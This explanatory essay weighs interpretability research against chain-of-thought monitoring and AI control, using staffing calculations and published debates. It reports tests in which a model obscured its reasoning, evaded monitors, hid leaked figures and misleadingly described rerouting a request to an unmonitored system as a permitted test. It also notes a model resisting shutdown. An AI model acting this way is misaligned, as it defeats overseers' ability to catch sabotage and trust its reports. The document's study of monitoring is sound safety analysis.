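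Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions along with strange instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

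OpenAI has not found the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture are not responsible. The increase in control coincided with an increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off completely.

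The decline has important limits. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so a plan that requires long written reasoning should still be visible. Monitors can also check a model's actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage the company's services, a highly sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

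Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

OpenAI also cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the sabotage results, but Astra's chain of thought was also less informative in tests without that instruction.

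Total risk may not rise with m, because p may be falling. If p halves while m doubles, the avoidable loss in the formula stays the same. On the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses for serious misbehaviour and only 34 of Astra's. Part of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. But if it caught 90% of Sol's cases, the true numbers would be equal only if it caught 42% of Astra's. A catch rate that low seems unlikely, since many of these cases involve visible actions such as deleting data. Astra is therefore probably better behaved than Sol on ordinary coding tasks and also harder to monitor.

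The case for interpretability would be stronger if d rose along with m. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which could in principle detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. But OpenAI hasn't shown that this can replace what it is losing, and says there is real uncertainty about whether any of its planned remedies will work.

### False assurance

More interpretability research could also do harm if people trust its tools too much. Suppose a model that has passed every other test still has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A tool that detects 20% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm would lower that chance only to 8.2% if it found nothing. If the tool detected 90% of them, finding nothing would lower the chance to 1.1%. A developer who believed the weaker tool was as good as the stronger one would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about seven.

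This mistake is most dangerous when it leads the developer to cut back on other tests. In the $48 million example, other methods catch 70 of every 100 serious flaws, and better interpretability catches another six. If overconfidence makes the developer miss more than six of those 70, or about one in 12, it catches fewer flaws than it would have without the tool. With d at 0.02, the tool catches fewer than one additional flaw per 100, so missing even one of the 70 would outweigh its benefit.

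In one example from OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored system while continuing genuine work on a benchmark. It misleadingly described the change as a narrow, permitted test. A specialised monitor could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions, but did not rate them suspicious enough to flag.

Interpretability tools such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders sometimes give plausible but false descriptions. Researchers check some of these descriptions against what the model wrote. Such checks will become harder as models write out less of their reasoning, which will also give developers more reason to rely on the tools.

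Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its report that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Developers who report a clean scan of a model's activations should include the same warning and state how often the tool detects flaws like the ones people are worried about. Before a scan, they can also decide which other tests they will run regardless of the result. Research that measures how often the tools are wrong would reduce false assurance even if it didn't improve them, so a shortage of that research is harmful in itself.

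## Deciding whether the next researcher should work on interpretability

Even if interpretability research is far behind its target, the next researcher may make more of a difference in monitoring, security or evaluations, which may be just as far behind.

### Whether other methods do the job better

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued for directing researchers to other work. He went through Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them, usually because another method does the same job more directly. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model misbehaves can test its behaviour, and someone who wants governments to cooperate can work on policy.

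Segerie also argues that interpretability tends to explain discoveries after other methods have made them. For example, language models can suddenly learn during training to copy a repeated sequence of tokens. Interpretability researchers traced this skill to parts of the model called induction heads. But ordinary tests during training had already revealed the sudden improvement, and he doubts that knowing the mechanism helps forecast the next one.

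Segerie was especially sceptical about detecting deception. A feature that responds to guns may only show that a model can recognise one. A deceptive model may also have no plan for a scan to find. Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may never have considered it, but may still seize power when the chance comes. Behavioural tests have much the same limit, so this isn't a reason to prefer them.

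The evidence since 2023 is mixed. In AuditBench, the best black-box tool clearly beat the white-box ones, as Segerie would have expected. But Anthropic's tools detected signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests even when it never wrote that it did. Segerie preferred to rely on reading models' reasoning instead. He gave about a 60% chance to the hypothesis that advanced systems would do their important reasoning in largely readable text, though the researcher who proposed it gave it only 20%. Models do now write out much of their reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra's is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so this alternative has become less dependable.

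One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* complained that Segerie had listed alternatives, including technical work for AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and public outreach, without showing that they were valuable. Segerie claimed that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, but later conceded that he would need numbers to be sure. The commenter was right, because listing the faults of one field can't show that another is better.

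*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to critics who think the whole approach is hopeless. One plausible way for interpretability to work is enough to answer them. For example, researchers might be able to understand how a model represents a chess position without first explaining all the low-level mechanisms. Such a possibility is a good reason not to abandon the field, but it doesn't show that the field needs another researcher.

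Chess also provides a counterexample to Segerie's doubt that people could learn anything new by examining a model's internals. He based that doubt partly on a study of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which had looked only for concepts that chess players already knew. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues found positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, then taught the grandmasters the concept behind the solution. Nanda knows of no other case in which researchers have extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. Segerie liked the study but expects future AI systems to teach people such concepts directly, without anyone studying their activations.

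### Adding a weak signal to a stronger one

Nanda agrees with Segerie that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI, although he once thought it was the only realistic way to. Nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out deception. But he doesn't expect any other method to offer a guarantee either. He told 80,000 Hours that offering one would be like guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

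He argues for interpretability because it makes different mistakes from other methods. Suppose behavioural tests catch 60 of 100 flaws and an interpretability tool catches only 30. If the tool is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the tests found it, it will catch 12 of the 40 they missed, for a total of 72. Improving the tests to catch 10% more flaws would raise the total only to 66. A researcher can therefore contribute more by building the interpretability tool than by improving the tests, even though the tool catches fewer flaws.

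That advantage disappears if both methods catch the same flaws, as with the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Nanda's argument therefore supports looking for flaws that behavioural tests miss more strongly than it supports building another detector for flaws those tests already catch.

A weak tool can also save money. Wiblin suggests in his summary of the interview that having a language model monitor every conversation might cost 100 times as much as using a probe. If a probe can check a batch of conversations for $1 and a language model can do it for $100, then running the probe on the whole batch and the language model on only the 2% that the probe flags costs $3. But any cases the probe misses never reach the language model.

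Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a "low chance" that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" and now sees a "high chance" that it will be a "medium big deal". Its expected value could be unchanged, since a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 are both worth 5. He isn't sure that the expected value of joining the field has fallen much, and he doesn't want people to cut investment drastically. The change does make one researcher's contribution less risky, because a better probe can be useful even if nobody ever understands a whole model, while work toward that understanding might have mattered only if the entire field succeeded.

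Even so, Nanda thinks interpretability attracts too large a share of safety researchers. According to Wiblin, he attributes this to the romance of understanding alien minds, good teaching materials and the small amount of computing power that beginners need. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of a 2023 course run by ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many people as those on other technical topics. These figures describe beginners three years ago, and Segerie was less confident that senior researchers had crowded into the field. He has since welcomed the wider choice of topics in such courses.

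### Contributions to capabilities

Commercial interest could be another reason for the field's popularity. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short essay by the commentator plex, compares interpretability with the US space race, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. AI companies may similarly support interpretability because it helps them find inefficiencies in their models. Researchers who think they are doing pure safety work could then be speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

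The comparison exaggerates the overlap between Apollo and missile development. Less than half of Apollo's budget went to launch vehicles, and NASA often adapted rockets the military had already designed. There are also simpler explanations for interpretability's popularity, such as its projects' clear goals and quick feedback. In a later note on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex acknowledges two more suggestions from commenters: the work trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs, and companies already know how to judge it.

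Several commenters also doubted that interpretability had made any major difference to capabilities. Plex had cited Hyena, an efficient model design that its developers tested on interpretability benchmarks, but a paper announcing a new design is weak evidence that the design is useful. Indirect influence is harder to rule out. Interpretability papers may have shaped how engineers think about models, just as a good mathematics textbook can help many researchers even if no one can name a discovery that depended on it.

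Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, supports interpretability research but worries that its success could also advance AI capabilities. Segerie quotes his advice to keep research private if it could advance them significantly. In 2023 Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to producing such research and that secrecy would slow the field's growth, but he expected it to find major capability improvements before it made AI safe. He wanted researchers at different organisations to share results within a network whose members promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

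If Soares is right, adding another researcher may become less valuable as the field succeeds, because the most useful results will also be the most dangerous to publish. Keeping them private would also withhold them from other safety researchers. Segerie initially shared this concern and even warned that interpretability might do more harm than good. He now thinks he was probably wrong, because the field has not significantly boosted capabilities.

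Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, cites practical improvements in the field's favour. In 2013, researchers developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studying how transformers track word order helped researchers design models that handle much longer texts.

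Potts, a Stanford researcher, uses the word-order example to answer a common objection, the Bitter Lesson. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that simple methods with more computing power usually beat systems that people design around their own knowledge. Potts replies that interpretability can identify what stops a simple method from scaling, as it did in this example, without building in human ideas about language. He also argues that people who would rather improve models now and leave the theory for later should still hope that somebody is working on the theory. That argument justifies having some researchers in the field, but not necessarily adding another.

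Some of Potts's examples count as interpretability only because he defines it broadly enough to include informal analysis of how networks behave. Ordinary machine-learning researchers might have done that work anyway. The examples also support plex's argument at least as much as Potts's, because they are about making models better at their tasks rather than safer.

Potts admits that in August 2025 he had no comparable success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and fixed the problem by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody examined the model's circuits or activations. The record has improved since then. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic's interpretability tools helped trace Claude's unexpected replies in foreign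 languages to faulty training data.

If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to attack it with difficult prompts. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become less adequate as the stakes rise. This division seems sensible, though he doesn't say how many people should work on each. His advice that the field diversify away from AI safety fits less well with this goal, since it would probably increase the share of work that improves capabilities.

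Research that advances both safety and capabilities can be worthwhile. If a project brings a reliable detector forward by six months and dangerous models forward by two, it narrows the gap between them by four months. If it instead brings the models forward by eight months, the gap grows by two. Nobody has measured either effect, but some projects are clearly less risky than others. For example, a test for hidden deception is less useful for building a stronger model than a map of where the model wastes computing power. In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex suggests that researchers ask who will cite their work rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

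### What one more person would add

Researchers in a small field may have left more of the easy problems unsolved. A common way to represent this is to assume that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of its staff:

V = k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of researchers and k is the field's importance. Under this assumption, going from 10 people to 20 adds as much as going from 100 to 200. One more person adds

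k × ln((n + 1) ÷ n) ≈ k ÷ n

The values for n come from McAleese's 2025 count, which gave each organisation a single category. In the table, k is always 1, on the assumption that every field is equally important. The table includes AI control, which develops safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them.

| Field | FTEs | Value of one more person | Compared with interpretability |
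|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 0.008 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 0.010 | 1.2 times |
| AI control | 11 | 0.091 | 11 times |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 0.250 | About 30 times |

On these figures, the next person should clearly work on chain-of-thought monitoring. The other assumptions matter much more than the approximation, since using the exact formula only lowers the advantage from about 30 times to 27.

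McAleese's count of four chain-of-thought monitoring researchers covers a single organisation, Geodesic. He listed OpenAI's 15 safety researchers and Google DeepMind's 30 under other headings, though some of them may have worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. If 20 did, the field had 24 people, and its advantage over interpretability falls to about five times. The boundaries between fields are also arbitrary. If McAleese had divided interpretability into 30 specialities of about four people, each would look as neglected as chain-of-thought monitoring.

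The formula also gives absurd results for very small fields. As n approaches zero, the value of another person becomes infinite, so the best choice would always be a subject that nobody studies, however pointless. A more reasonable version is

V = k × ln(1 + n ÷ m)

where one more person adds about k ÷ (n + m). The constant m prevents the first few researchers from seeming impossibly valuable. If m is 20, monitoring's original advantage of 30 times shrinks to about six. Nobody knows the right value of m, and the answer depends heavily on it.

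Fields also differ in importance, and under the original formula, total value is highest when each field's staff is proportional to its importance, k. If interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring were equally important, each should have 63 of their 126 researchers. The actual split would be right only if interpretability were about 30 times as important. Few people would claim that, so monitoring was probably understaffed in 2025 if the count was anywhere near correct, although this isn't enough to show that a particular researcher should switch.

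A small field may be unable to use many newcomers. If it has four researchers who can each supervise two people, the ninth newcomer has nobody to learn from. Outsiders may also be unable to work on some of the most important problems, because whether a model's reasoning stays readable depends partly on how its developer trains it. Interpretability has more people who can teach. According to Wiblin's interview notes, Nanda takes on about eight trainees every six months through MATS, a research training programme where beginners can produce a conference paper within a few months.

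People are not interchangeable either. Nanda told Wiblin that safety researchers put too much weight on how neglected a field is and too little on who is good at what. He thinks he would be much less effective in another field, even ignoring his experience. Three modest corrections can therefore remove most of monitoring's apparent advantage:

- With 24 people in monitoring instead of four, the advantage is about 5 times.
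- If interpretability is also twice as important, it falls to about 2.5 times.
- If the person would be half as productive in monitoring, it falls to about 1.3 times.

All three corrections are guesses, and a difference of 1.3 times is too small to base a career choice on. With other guesses, the advantage could remain large. The calculation still shows which facts someone needs to find out before choosing, especially how many people already work on a problem and whether they could supervise another researcher.

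### The choice for academics, companies and funders

For an academic, skill and supervision will often matter more than the size of the field. Someone who already knows interpretability well has little reason to start again elsewhere. A new student without a strong preference should seriously consider smaller fields, particularly if a good supervisor is available. Segerie points out that interpretability places in MATS were among the most competitive, and that many rejected applicants lost motivation as a result. The next applicant may therefore take a place from someone almost as good, which adds much less than an extra researcher would.

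Reading the reasoning of an open-weight model also needs little computing power, so cost doesn't have to decide the matter. Nanda told Wiblin that people outside the large companies could have used a good open reasoning model to do his team's study of why Gemini resisted shutdown. He recommends that beginners start with two-week projects, which would also let a student try both fields before choosing.

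A company has a stronger case for putting its next person on interpretability because nobody else can examine the internals of its closed models. But that person could also improve the safeguards on those models, which outsiders can't do either. Segerie similarly says that interpretability's opportunity costs can be especially large at big companies. The company can compare the two options using its own records. The next person should work on interpretability if monitors catch most problems but investigators can't explain why they happen, and on safeguards if investigators already know the causes but nobody has time to fix them.

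AI assistants could change that comparison. Nanda expects them to make research labour cheaper, which would leave computing power as the main constraint. That would favour interpretability projects that need less of it. But according to Wiblin, the sparse autoencoders that Nanda's team built for Gemma 2 took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3. A company short of computing power should consider a project's computing and storage needs as well as salaries.

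The value of a single extra person is the wrong measure for a funder, because a funder can change how many people a field can employ. Suppose it can pay for 20 researchers. Using McAleese's numbers and the original formula, expanding chain-of-thought monitoring from 4 to 24 people adds ln(24 ÷ 4), or 1.79, while expanding interpretability from 122 to 142 adds 0.15. The gain from monitoring is about 12 times as large, rather than 30 times, because later recruits add less than the first. The funder can also pay for supervisors and shared tools, which would help a small field absorb the new researchers.

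A funder should also ask what would happen without its money. If a company would otherwise have paid for 60% of a $1 million interpretability programme, a grant covering the full budget adds only $400,000 of new research. If other sources would have covered only 10%, the same grant adds $900,000. This favours projects that companies have little reason to support, such as independent tests of how often interpretability tools are wrong. A funder can therefore reasonably turn down one interpretability project and pay for another, even if it thinks the field has enough people.
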